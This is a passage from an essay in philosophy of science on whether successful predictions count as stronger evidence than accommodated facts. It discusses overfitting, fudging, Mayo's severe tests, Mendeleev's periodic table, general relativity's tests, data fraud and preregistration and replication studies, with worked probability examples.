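The search can be spread across many people. If 1,000 laboratories each try one version and only the most successful laboratory publishes, readers will see a single impressive result on data that the laboratory really did hold out.

Murray and Onken advise against evaluating many alternatives on the test set. A developer should choose between models using one set of held-out data and measure the chosen model's performance on another. Larger tests also help. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, the best of 1,000 guessers would get only about 51.6% right.

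### Networks that fit the noise

According to Douglas and Magnus, the philosopher Paul Churchland gave an example of overfitting in 1989 in which a neural network learns to distinguish rocks from underwater mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can in effect store the right answer for every echo in its training data, and it will then give wrong answers for new ones. A simpler network cannot store all the answers, so it can succeed only by finding a general pattern.

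This is still a real danger, but not an inevitable one. Very large networks can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. *What is overfitting?* quotes Mikhail Belkin, who wrote in 2021 that "fitting noisy training data exactly does not necessarily result in poor generalization", contrary to a deeply ingrained intuition among statisticians.

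The spring shows how this is possible. Take the straight line and add a very narrow spike at each of the five readings, just long enough to reach it. The new curve passes exactly through every reading and has seven parameters, two for the line and one for each spike. With six weights it predicts 12.2 centimetres, the same as the straight line. It does worse than the line only if we hang exactly one, two, three, four or five weights again, because there it repeats our old errors. The degree-four curve predicted badly because of the bends it needed to pass through every reading, rather than because of the exact fit itself.

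Infinitely many curves pass through any five points, so it matters greatly which one a fitting procedure selects. A common explanation of benign overfitting is that the usual training methods for large networks tend to produce smoother solutions among the many that fit the data exactly. If so, we can predict little about how a network will behave from its number of parameters alone.

Akaike's criterion would give absurd results here. Imagine a network with a billion parameters that learns to sort a million pictures into two kinds and gets every one right with complete confidence. Its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible, and subtracting the number of parameters gives a score of −1,000,000,000. Tossing a fair coin for each picture has no adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of about −693,000, so it scores far higher. Akaike's theorem doesn't apply to models with more parameters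 than data points, so an evaluator can't use the formula to check such a network for overfitting.

*What is overfitting?* suggests that part of the puzzle comes from the two meanings of "overfitting". The word can mean that a model does much worse on new data than on its training data, or that a simpler model would do better on new data. Benign overfitting is surprising only to someone who uses the second meaning and expects simpler models to do better. The abstract treats simplicity as a stand-in for how well supported a model is, and recommends the simplest model only when everything else is equal. *Model Selection* similarly claims that preferring simple hypotheses is a way of relying on background facts. We prefer the straight line for the spring because we have good reason to think springs stretch smoothly, and the line with spikes is consistent with this almost everywhere.

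Benign overfitting weakens only the part of Hitchcock and Sober's argument that relies on counting parameters. Someone evaluating a very large network is usually like someone who can't see Penny's and Annie's theories. She can't infer much from a perfect fit to the training data, since good and bad networks can both achieve one. But accurate predictions of data that nobody used for training or for choosing between versions are still evidence that the network has learned a pattern. Douglas and Magnus anticipated this when they wrote that prediction can protect against overfitting where Akaike's criterion doesn't apply.

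The protection covers only data of a similar kind. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that most fitted models are local approximations, so a model can become less accurate when the inputs change even if the relationship it describes stays the same. A straight line describes a spring well under light loads, for example, but hanging 50 weights on the spring may stretch it permanently. Cross-validation on the first five readings would not have revealed this.

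## Prediction as a check on the theorist's conduct

Besides overfitting noise, a theorist can damage a theory by making it fit an accurate fact. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. This explained why a log leaves only a little ash, but some substances gain weight when they burn. Heating 100 grams of tin in air until it all turns to powder produces about 127 grams of powder. Barnes recounts that some defenders of phlogiston, such as Gren, replied that phlogiston has negative weight, so a metal becomes heavier by losing it.

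On this proposal, the phlogiston in the tin weighed −27 grams, so the theory now fitted the measurement. But chemists knew of nothing else with negative weight, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal clashed with the fact that many things get lighter when they burn. To explain this, a defender would have had to suppose that a burning log also gives off something heavy. Even some supporters of phlogiston were unconvinced.

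### Fudging

The philosopher Peter Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, defended predictivism with an argument that starts from a conflict between two things scientists want. They want a theory to cover many different facts, and they want it to be simple. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an encyclopedia covers many facts and a theory that ignores the evidence can be as simple as you like. A theorist faced with an awkward fact may therefore sacrifice some simplicity, "perhaps subconsciously", by adding a complication that covers it. Lipton calls this *fudging*.

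A theorist who doesn't yet know the fact has no motive to fudge her theory to fit it, and wouldn't know how to even if she wanted to. She will use the simplest theory she has, and if her prediction comes true, the theory is both simple and accurate. Lipton compares her to a doctor in a drug trial whose judgement is more reliable because he doesn't know which patients received the drug, and so doesn't know what the "right" answer is supposed to be.

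Lipton rejects a more popular argument, which he illustrates with his two sons. One shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye. The other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. The argument likens accommodation to the second son's shot. Lipton replies, much as Howson did to Giere, that different data would still have refuted the accommodated theory, even though the theorist ran no risk of failing.

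Lipton also gives a simpler argument that he thinks is probably sound. Theorists can choose which predictions to test, so they can choose ones that allow precise measurements or provide a new kind of evidence, whereas they have to take known facts as they are. This explains why predictions are better evidence on the whole, but it doesn't show that a particular fact would have counted for more if someone had predicted it, which is why he needs the fudging argument.

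Fudging is a danger only when a known fact does not easily fit the theory. If a theorist knew a fact all along but her theory covered it without any changes, Lipton's argument gives no reason to discount that fact as evidence.

Chemists could see what was wrong with negative weight by looking at the theory, without asking when Gren had learned that metals gain weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lipton argues that such inspection isn't always enough, because scientists are imperfect judges of how well the parts of a theory fit together. A theorist may be sure that her own theory is coherent when her colleagues can see that it isn't. Knowing that she accommodated a fact gives everyone, including her, a reason to suspect a fudge that nobody has found.

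Suppose that 40% of theories that accommodated an awkward fact contain a fudge, compared with 5% of theories that predicted such a fact, and that a careful reader notices 70% of fudges but wrongly suspects a fudge in 10% of sound theories. If she finds nothing wrong with an accommodating theory, it still has an 18% chance of containing a fudge, compared with about 2% for a predicting theory. If she noticed 99% of fudges, both chances would be below 1%. Inspection therefore makes it less important whether a theory predicted or accommodated the fact, but the distinction would become irrelevant only if inspection were nearly perfect.

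### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo judges a theorist's conduct by how easily it could have led to a mistake. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, states that a hypothesis H passes a *severe test* with data x if it meets two conditions:

1. x fits H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit with H, or no fit at all.

Mayo (2014) thinks the common rule against using the same data both to construct a hypothesis and to support it comes from a worry that a good fit would be easy to achieve even if the hypothesis were false. Such a fit is not good evidence. But a hypothesis built from the data can still have a good fit that would be hard to achieve if it were false.

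Her example of the class average shows how. Suppose five students score 520, 580, 610, 640 and 700, and their teacher calculates that the average is 610. Correct arithmetic would not have given 610 if the average were anything else, so the claim that the average is 610 has passed about as severe a test as possible.

Mayo uses the example to find the mistake in Giere's argument that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it. Giere reasoned that such a hypothesis will fit the facts "no matter what". As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this could mean "no matter what the data are" or "no matter whether the hypothesis is true". The teacher was bound to announce an average that fitted the scores, whatever they were, but she was not bound to announce 610 even if it was false.

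Negative-weight phlogiston fails Mayo's test. If tin had lost weight when heated, Gren could have given phlogiston a positive weight, and if the tin's weight had not changed, he could have given it none. Mayo describes a general procedure of this kind, in which the theorist explains every awkward result with a new assumption and never gives up the theory. A theorist who follows it would keep the theory even if it were false, so the resulting fit is no evidence for the theory.

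However, it can be legitimate to explain away an awkward result. Of the three sets of results from the 1919 eclipse expeditions, two supported Einstein's theory and one seemed to refute it. Physicists discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mayo thinks that the claim about the mirror had itself passed a severe test, even though physicists arrived at it by examining the results it explained away. (Hudson argued in 2003 that there was reason to question whether those results were unreliable. Mayo answered that they were suspect enough to discard.)

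### Searching through many correlations

In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The study found a number of high correlations, but it covered so many possible connections that some high correlations would probably have appeared by chance. An investigator who picks out the high correlations afterwards and proposes hypotheses to match them has not tested those hypotheses severely.

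Mayo gives a similar example. A researcher compares adolescents who were breast-fed with those who weren't. She tests 20 *null hypotheses*, each being that the two groups don't differ in some respect, such as diabetes, heart disease or psychological problems. She tests each at the 5% level, so if there is no real difference, she still has a 5% chance of finding one. She finds a difference in psychological problems, reports it, and ignores the other 19 results.

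Suppose that all 20 null hypotheses are true and that the tests are independent of each other. The chance that any one test correctly finds nothing is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64**

Mayo therefore gives the reported difference a severity of only about 0.36. It would have been 0.95 if the researcher had chosen, before seeing the data, to test only for psychological problems. The chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five tests and over 99% with 100, and a machine that writes thousands of theories can run many more tests than that.

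The researcher could correct for her many comparisons by testing each hypothesis at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. She could also test a new group of adolescents for only the difference in psychological problems. If there is no real difference, she again has only a 5% chance of finding one. The second remedy is a prediction, and it works even if nobody knows how many comparisons she made the first time.

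A researcher with only one hypothesis can also mislead people by collecting data until the result looks significant. Mayo notes that if the measurements follow a bell curve, the result is certain to look significant eventually, even if there is no effect.

The figures on psychological problems fit the hypothesis equally well whether the researcher made one comparison or 20. A Bayesian can still care about the search because of Keynes's point about prior reasons. Suppose the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the researcher chose psychological problems for a good reason, so that a real difference was as likely as not, her positive result makes it 94% probable. If she was searching through possible differences of which only one in 20 is real, the same result makes it 46% probable. A reader who doesn't know about the search is likely to assume the first case and be far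 too confident.

### Whether severity means one thing or two

Hitchcock and Sober argued that Mayo needs one notion of severity to approve of harmless accommodation and a different one to condemn the search. Their example of harmless accommodation was Marsha's measurement of her desk as about 150 centimetres wide. They considered two readings of the second condition. A "rigid" reading applies it only to the hypothesis the researcher actually proposed, while a "non-rigid" reading applies it to whatever hypothesis she would have proposed if the data had been different. The table compares these with Mayo's own reading.

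| Reading | What would have to be improbable | Marsha's desk | Search through 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | So good a fit with this hypothesis, if it is false | Passes | Passes |
| Non-rigid | So good a fit with whatever she would have proposed, if this hypothesis is false | Fails | Fails |
| Mayo's | That her procedure leads her to a false hypothesis | Passes | Fails |

Marsha should pass and the search should fail, so neither of the readings that Hitchcock and Sober considered is right in both cases. Mayo replies that they left out the correct one. She argues that a good measurement ought to vary with the width of the desk, so it is no objection that Marsha would have reported about 200 centimetres if the desk had been that wide. Marsha's procedure would be at fault if it often gave a *wrong* width, but it rarely does. The search, however, often gives a wrong answer when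 there is nothing to find. Mayo maintains that severity is defined the same way in both cases and only the calculation differs.

Mayo's reply succeeds for these examples, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the procedure. If the researcher tested 80 other differences last year, it isn't obvious whether the relevant chance of a false positive is 64% or over 99%. Mayo puts the burden on the researcher to show that the hypothesis has been well tested. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which tests count as part of the same search.

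Mayo has a good answer to people who complain, as Leplin did, that the theorist's state of mind is irrelevant. The number of comparisons a researcher made is a fact about what she did, like her sample size, and it affects her chance of error, whatever she intended.

### Staking credibility on a theory

Barnes thinks use-novelty focuses on the wrong part of a theorist's conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we should ask which evidence someone relied on when she *endorsed* a theory, rather than when she built it. In his sense, someone endorses a theory by publicly stating a probability for it that is at least as high as the evaluator's own, and high enough that a later success would add to the endorser's credibility. A fact is *endorsement-novel* if the endorser did not rely on observations of it.

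Suppose a chemist devises a theory to fit the boiling point of a liquid, but doesn't believe the theory. Years later she finds strong reasons for it that have nothing to do with boiling points, and she endorses it for those reasons alone. The boiling point is then endorsement-novel, because she was willing to stake her reputation on the theory without relying on it, though it isn't use-novel, because she built the theory around it. Barnes's definition also allows for degrees, since someone who endorses a theory more strongly predicts its consequences more strongly. And it preserves the traditional view, which Maher gave up, that how someone discovered a theory doesn't matter.

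Barnes's argument is about evaluators who treat other scientists' opinions as evidence. In his examples, Eva evaluates a theory T that entails a fact N. Peter and Alex both endorse T, but only Alex relies on observations of N in doing so.

A simplified numerical example shows what Eva can learn from Peter. Before hearing from him, she gives T a probability of 0.1. She doesn't know what background beliefs led him to endorse T, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are right. If they are, T has a probability of 0.8, and if they aren't, it stays at 0.1. If T is false, N has a probability of 0.2.

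- **From the endorsement itself**, Eva learns that Peter has some reason to believe T. This raises her probability for T from 0.1 to 0.45 before anyone has looked for N.
- **From its success**, she learns that N is true, which raises T to 0.80. It also raises the probability that Peter's background beliefs are right from 0.5 to 0.75. If those beliefs lead him to endorse another theory, and the other figures are the same, she should give that theory a probability of about 0.63 rather than 0.45.

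If Alex endorsed T only because it fits N, Eva learns nothing from him beyond N itself, which raises her probability for T from 0.1 to 0.36. His endorsement gives her no background beliefs for N to confirm. The gap between the two cases would be smaller if she thought Alex probably had other reasons too.

The first part of this is close to Keynes's view that people who predict usually have prior reasons. Barnes adds that success is evidence for those reasons, even if Eva never finds out what they are. Douglas and Magnus point out that these reasons may include habits and skills that the scientist couldn't write down. If so, her success mainly shows that she is an expert. They also note that someone who doubts that science discovers the truth about unobservable things can accept most of the argument, by taking success as evidence that a scientist's background beliefs are reliable for making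 predictions.

All this assumes that Peter and Alex are as confident as their evidence warrants. Barnes also considers endorsers who aren't, perhaps because they feel social pressure to support a theory whatever its merits. People tend to suspect accommodators of this, so Eva can protect herself by giving more weight to predictions. This problem differs from fudging, which is a fault in the theory rather than in the endorser's confidence.

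### What a judge would need to know

The fudging argument would lose its force if a judge knew that the theorist hadn't changed the theory to fit the fact. A draft dated before the theorist learned of the fact would be good evidence of this if it already contained the same assumptions.

To apply Mayo's argument, a judge would need a complete list of the comparisons the researcher made and the researcher's rules for choosing what to report and when to stop collecting data. The judge could then work out the severity of the test without asking whether anyone had predicted the result. This information wouldn't strengthen a correlation found through a wide search. But if the list showed only one comparison, it would give the same assurance as an announcement made in advance.

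Barnes's argument would require the judge to know the endorsers' reasons. If Eva learned that Alex held the same background beliefs as Peter, for equally good reasons, she should give T a probability of 0.80 in his case too, because N supports those beliefs regardless of who knew of it first.

Some of this information is much easier to get than the rest. A researcher can publish her list of comparisons and write down many of her reasons, but she can't report a fudge she didn't notice.

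## Historical cases, replication data and the case for accommodation

In *Dynamics of Theory Change*, the historian Stephen Brush (1995) asked whether scientists, other things being equal, give more weight to successful predictions of new facts than to successful deductions of known ones. Philosophers had mostly treated this as a question of logic or of what scientists ought to do, and historians had rarely studied it. Two much-discussed cases are Mendeleev's periodic table and Einstein's general theory of relativity.

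### Mendeleev's missing elements

Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and saw that similar properties recurred at intervals. The pattern had gaps, which he attributed to elements that nobody had found yet. In 1871 he named three of them eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon, and described their properties in detail. Paul Lecoq de Boisbaudran found the first in 1875 and called it gallium. Lars Nilson found scandium, the second, in 1879, and Clemens Winkler found germanium, the third, in 1886. (Maher dates gallium to 1874, a year too early.)

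According to Maher, chemists were sceptical of Mendeleev's predictions in 1871, grew much more confident after the discovery of gallium, and expected to find germanium once they had found scandium. If a predicted element counts for no more than a fitted one, the evidence for germanium grew only from the 62 elements in the 1871 table to 64, which can't explain such a large change in confidence. Maher concludes that the two new elements impressed chemists because Mendeleev had predicted them.

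His argument about reliable methods can account for a change of this size. Suppose chemists in 1871 gave Mendeleev's method of finding patterns a 30% chance of being sound. If it was sound, each missing element had an 80% chance of being found with roughly the properties he predicted, and otherwise a 10% chance. Their confidence that germanium would be found as predicted should then have been 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The discovery of gallium would have raised it to 0.64, and the discovery of scandium to 0.78.

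In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) doubt that chemists' confidence changed in this way. Mendeleev's first table, published in 1869, already had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, where scandium, gallium and germanium later went. So chemists could never judge the published table only by how well it fitted known elements. Chemists also seem to have taken the table seriously from the start. The 1869 paper appeared in German almost immediately, which was unusual for Russian chemistry, and the German chemist Lothar Meyer had independently arrived at essentially the same table.

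Maher's only evidence of greater enthusiasm after the discoveries is the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882. But Mendeleev shared the medal with Meyer, who had predicted no new elements. The citation, which Scerri and Worrall reprint in full, praises the "marvellous regularity" with which the properties of seven known elements recur in the next seven, and doesn't mention gallium or scandium.

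This is awkward for Maher, but a predictivist can fairly reply that the citation for a shared medal will naturally describe what both recipients did. The discoveries may have persuaded the Society that the regularity was real, even if the medal then honoured only the regularity. The medal is therefore weak evidence for either side, as is the later award to John Newlands. When Newlands put a similar scheme to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* dates his medal to 1887, the year after Winkler found germanium. But Newlands had also predicted an element of weight 73, very close to germanium's.

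Scerri and Worrall also argue that Mendeleev's record looks better than it was because people remember the successes. The historian William Brock lists nine further elements that Mendeleev predicted, of which five were discovered and four were not. Mendeleev also expected six elements between hydrogen and lithium that don't exist. In 1904 he wrote that it was "impossible to deny" that some elements are lighter than hydrogen, and calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for one of them, which he thought made up the aether. Even his famous successes included errors. He expected gallium's melting point to be between those of aluminium and indium, but it is 30 °C, which is below both.

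If we add the three famous elements and the six that don't exist to Brock's list, Mendeleev was right about 8 of 18 elements. (Scerri and Worrall avoid such counts because Mendeleev had better grounds for some predictions than for others.) That is far better than the 10% I allowed an unsound method above. Most of the failures came to light long after 1882, so they aren't evidence of how confident chemists were at the time. But given those failures, anyone who regarded the discovery of germanium as certain was probably overconfident.

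In a 1996 study, Brush examined late nineteenth-century chemistry journals and textbooks, mostly American and British. Journals mentioned the periodic law much more often after the discovery of gallium, and most of the increase was clearly connected with Mendeleev's prediction. Brush concluded that many chemists gave a predicted element more credit than an accommodated one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" Two predictions could outweigh 62 accommodations only if each prediction counted more than thirty-one times as much as each accommodation. This was the first case Brush had found in which scientists gave predictions substantial extra weight.

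Scerri and Worrall think his evidence doesn't support this conclusion. More frequent mentions show that chemists were paying attention, but people can pay attention to a prediction without thinking it is better evidence. Scerri and Worrall argue that two other achievements mattered as much as the new elements: finding a place for argon, a gas discovered later, and correcting the accepted atomic weights of several known elements. The corrections don't obviously help their case, though, because Mendeleev rejected the accepted weights instead of fitting his table to them. He took a risk that Meyer considered rash, and a predictivist can count his successful corrections as predictions.

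The deepest disagreement is over how strongly gallium would have supported Mendeleev's periodic table if it had been discovered before he published the table in 1869. Lecoq found gallium with a spectroscope, without knowing of Mendeleev's work, and could just as well have found it in 1868. Scerri and Worrall consider it "frankly bizarre" to think that gallium would then have supported the table much less. On Worrall's view, it would have supported the table just as strongly, because Mendeleev didn't need gallium to construct it.

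I think they are right if we can tell that Mendeleev would have left a place for gallium anyway. But he could adjust his table fairly easily, and he drew up at least 65 versions of it, published and unpublished. A chemist who saw gallium in its place in a table drawn up after 1868 would have had to work out whether the pattern required that place or Mendeleev had made room for it. Chemists didn't have to work this out, because he published the gap before gallium was discovered.

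### Mercury and the eclipse

General relativity is a better comparison because one of its famous successes involved a known fact and another involved a new one. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and astronomers had known since 1859 that it turns slightly more than Newton's theory implies. The University of Central Florida's *Black Holes and Curved Spacetime* gives Einstein's figure for the extra turning as 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree), very close to what astronomers observed. Einstein's theory also implies that the sun bends passing starlight. The same textbook takes the predictivist view of this second test, saying that because nobody had observed the effect before, it "would thus provide an excellent confirmation".

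Arthur Eddington and his colleagues observed the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919. According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, bad weather and the First World War had foiled several earlier attempts, and Einstein roughly doubled his predicted figure in 1916. An accurate measurement before then would have refuted the old figure, and the new one would have looked like an adjustment to fit the data, even if Einstein had reached it by the same reasoning.

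Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, examined how physicists weighed the bending of starlight against Mercury's orbit as evidence for the theory. In the two or three years after the eclipse, most of those who published comments treated them as equally strong. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as stronger evidence. Astronomers could measure the orbit more accurately than the bending of starlight, and calculating it depended on a deeper part of the theory.

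Brush found that the bending of starlight was less secure evidence than Mercury's orbit because it was new. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit in Newton's terms without finding anything plausible, so a good alternative to Einstein's explanation seemed unlikely. Hardly anyone had thought about the bending of starlight, so a rival explanation might appear at any time. About ten years passed before the astronomer Robert Trumpler could plausibly claim that no other theory accounted for the measurements.

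Suppose there was initially a 30% chance that each effect had a good explanation other than Einstein's, and that decades of work would find such an explanation 90% of the time if it existed. If the search fails, the chance drops to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. In 1919 it would have been about 4% for Mercury's orbit and still 30% for the bending of starlight. This advantage of old evidence doesn't depend on anything the theorist did, and it shrinks as people have time to look for other explanations of the new result too.

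In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave the bending of light extra credit for being a prediction. He also cites the astronomer Donald Menzel, who in 1929 gave several of the theory's predictions the same extra credit. Brush concludes that the main benefit of predicting something new was favourable publicity, which made physicists take seriously a theory they might otherwise have ignored. According to the American Physical Society, most astronomers had accepted the theory by 1930 because of Mercury's orbit, a second confirmation of the bending of light, and measurements of the reddening of light by gravity.

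Predictivists have two good replies. First, as Brush concedes, the two results also differed in accuracy and in how deeply they tested the theory, so physicists could have given prediction some extra weight and still preferred the Mercury result. Second, Brush was looking for an effect of temporal novelty, while most modern predictivists care about use-novelty. If physicists believed that Einstein had built his theory without using Mercury's orbit, these predictivists would expect them to give the Mercury result full credit.

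Mercury's orbit probably did help Einstein choose his equations. John Earman and Clark Glymour found a 1915 letter from him to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that strongly suggests this. As far as we know, nobody else was aware of it at the time, so it can't have affected how physicists judged the theory.

It is less clear how much it should have affected them. Choosing among a few candidate equations is a much weaker kind of fitting than setting a parameter to give 43 seconds of arc. Suppose Einstein had considered five candidates, each equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100 seconds. Each would have had a 2% chance of landing within one second of 43 by luck, so there would have been about a 10% chance that at least one did. If the true theory was certain to give the right value, the match would still be substantial evidence for Einstein's theory, favouring it by about 10 to 1, compared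 with 50 to 1 if he had considered only one candidate.

### What people without training think

Philosophers often assume that most people prefer predictions over accommodations. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested this with 101 online participants and a story about two doctors. A patient describes his symptoms to both doctors and takes 20 routine tests. One doctor diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 will be positive. The other sees the results before diagnosing a different disease, Morinus. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely each diagnosis was and how reliable each doctor was, then explained the ratings. Half the participants read about the accommodating doctor first, which made no significant difference.

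On average, participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). They also gave his diagnosis a higher probability, but this difference was significant on one standard test (p = 0.019) and not on another (p = 0.068). When explaining their probabilities, 29 participants favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the accommodation and 59 had no preference.

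Many of the reasons people gave would be familiar to philosophers. Those who favoured the prediction often said, as Maher would, that the first doctor must have more expertise. Those who favoured the accommodation said that it is better to see all the evidence before reaching a conclusion, or that the first doctor would look for results that confirmed his view. Some of those who suspected this bias seem to have misread the story, because neither doctor had any control over the tests.

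I was surprised that so many people were indifferent, because someone who picks three of 20 tests at random has only a 1 in 1,140 chance of picking those three. But the experiment may understate people's preference for prediction. Every participant saw both doctors, and the first doctor's success may have made the test results seem more informative in general, which would also help the second doctor. The two doctors also made different diagnoses, so the study doesn't reproduce the case of Penny and Annie, who have the same theory. Strittmatter and colleagues recommend an experiment in which both doctors reach the same diagnosis.

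### Dellsén on fraud

The participants had reason to worry about the predicting doctor's bias. Lipton worried about theorists who fudge, but *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that an experimenter testing a prediction knows what result the theory requires. Brush gives an example in which this knowledge may have worked against the theory. The astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had one photographic plate from the 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's prediction. He averaged it with another that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

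Dellsén turns this worry into an argument for accommodation. It has two steps:

1. A scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to invent or alter data so that they agree with it. A scientist who builds a theory afterwards has no theory to protect while she collects the data, and can get a good fit honestly by changing the theory. Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate.
2. If accurate data would support a theory, then the more likely the data are to be accurate, the more probable the theory is.

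The second step relies on a rule from Richard Jeffrey for evidence that we aren't sure of. If H is the theory and D is the claim that the data are accurate, the new probability of H is

**P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not-D) × P(not-D)**

where the two probabilities of D and not-D are the new ones. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.6 if the data are accurate and 0.1 if they aren't. If accommodated data are accurate 98% of the time and predicted data 90% of the time, the theory has a probability of 0.59 when it accommodated the data and 0.55 when it predicted them.

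Dellsén's argument covers sincere mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays don't exist. At least some of them seem to have sincerely thought they saw what they expected to see.

He also cites Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance imply that certain crosses should produce three yellow peas for every green one. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded in 1936 that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data. This one ratio isn't suspicious, because Mendel counted 8,023 peas, and an honest count of that many would give a ratio at least this close about one time in ten. Fisher's case depended on such close agreement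 in experiment after experiment.

Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had done so. Both figures may be too low, since they depend on people's willingness to report misconduct. The surveys also counted scientists rather than results, so they don't show what fraction of successful predictions relied on bad data.

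The argument for accommodation is valid, but the effect may be small compared with the advantage of prediction. In the earlier example of good and bad methods, a theory had a probability of about 0.55 if the scientist predicted the result and 0.26 if she accommodated it. Because the theory entailed the result, it is false if the result is false, so the accuracy figures above lower these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.25. For accommodation to give the theory the higher probability, more than half of all successful predictions would have to rest on false data.

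Dellsén accepts that prediction often has advantages too, and thinks that usually both kinds of advantage are present and it is hard to tell which is larger. Accommodation clearly has the larger advantage only when we already know everything we could have learned from the prediction, such as how reliable the theorist's method is, but aren't sure about the data. He suggests that this balance may explain why Brush found so little preference for prediction among scientists. I doubt it, because the reasons Brush reports are about rival explanations and the quality of measurements. If physicists had discounted the eclipse results mainly because they suspected fraud, I would expect more of them to have said so.

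The best predictivist reply is that someone other than the theorist can do the test. Dellsén's argument loses most of its force if the person who collects the data has no stake in the theory, or if others can easily check the result. For example, according to STEM Learning (2016), Lecoq first measured the density of gallium as 4.9 grams per cubic centimetre, when Mendeleev expected 6.0. Mendeleev asked him to check, and the corrected figure was 5.9. Mendeleev's request looks like the kind of pressure on data that Dellsén warns about, but Lecoq had initially resisted the idea that his element was the one Mendeleev had predicted, and anyone with a sample of gallium can confirm the correction.

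(The story does illustrate a subtler bias. Nobody would have asked Lecoq to check again if he had got 6.0 the first time, even by mistake.)

Dellsén recommends that climate scientists tell the public about data their models accommodated as well as data they predicted, since sceptics can't reasonably claim that someone fabricated old data to suit a model that didn't exist yet. That's a fair point about fraud, but accommodated data won't reassure a sceptic who thinks that modellers can adjust their models to fit anything.

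### Syrjänen and the problems of predictors

In a 2023 article in *Synthese*, which Rubin discusses, the philosopher Pekka Syrjänen argues more broadly that philosophers have concentrated on what can go wrong with accommodation, that predictors face problems of their own, and that neither approach has much advantage over the other.

Successful predictions can mislead because theorists can choose which predictions to talk about. Suppose a theorist makes 20 predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck. She has about a 61% chance of getting at least two right. If she mentions only those, her record will look like Mendeleev's in 1879. Experimenters can also create a false success, since one who knows the predicted value can keep looking for errors until her result matches it, and then stop.

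A predictivist can reply that these problems are easier to prevent than fudging. The theorist can publish all her predictions in advance, and someone else can test them by a procedure fixed beforehand. So even if predictions and accommodations are ordinarily about equally trustworthy, predictions may be more trustworthy when both are handled carefully. How much more depends on how often each kind of problem occurs, and there are some data on this.

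### Preregistration and replication

Researchers *preregister* a study when they publish a dated hypothesis and test plan before they see the results. This makes it hard to pass off an accommodation as a prediction. In a *registered report*, a journal also agrees, before anyone knows the results, to publish the study.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, which researchers may make because they doubt the original result. But even among the other registered reports, only about half supported their first hypothesis.

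Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a similar difference in medicine in 2015. They looked at 55 large trials concerning heart disease, funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the main measure in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Nearly half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, which a researcher free to choose afterwards could have presented as the main one. (Better standard treatment may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.)

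These figures look like strong support for predictivism, but they are ambiguous. Suppose that psychologists test hypotheses of which 52% are true, and that their studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. Then 44% of studies will be successful, and about one success in 18 will be false. There are at least two ways to get from here to 96%:

| | What happens | Successful among published studies | False among the successes | Successes that should replicate |
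|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective publication | Journals publish every success but only 3% of failures | 96% | 5% | 76% |
| Flexible analysis | Researchers adjust hypotheses and analyses until every true hypothesis and 92% of false ones succeed | 96% | 46% | 46% |

With selective publication, a success in an ordinary study is as trustworthy as one in a registered report. Flexible analysis makes successes far less trustworthy, and only it involves accommodation. We can't tell from the difference between the 96% and 44% success rates which of the two is happening.

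In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. That is well below the table's figure for selective publication alone, and closer to its figure for flexible analysis. The comparison is rough because selective publication also favours studies that overestimate an effect, so a replication designed around the published estimate may be too small to detect the real effect.

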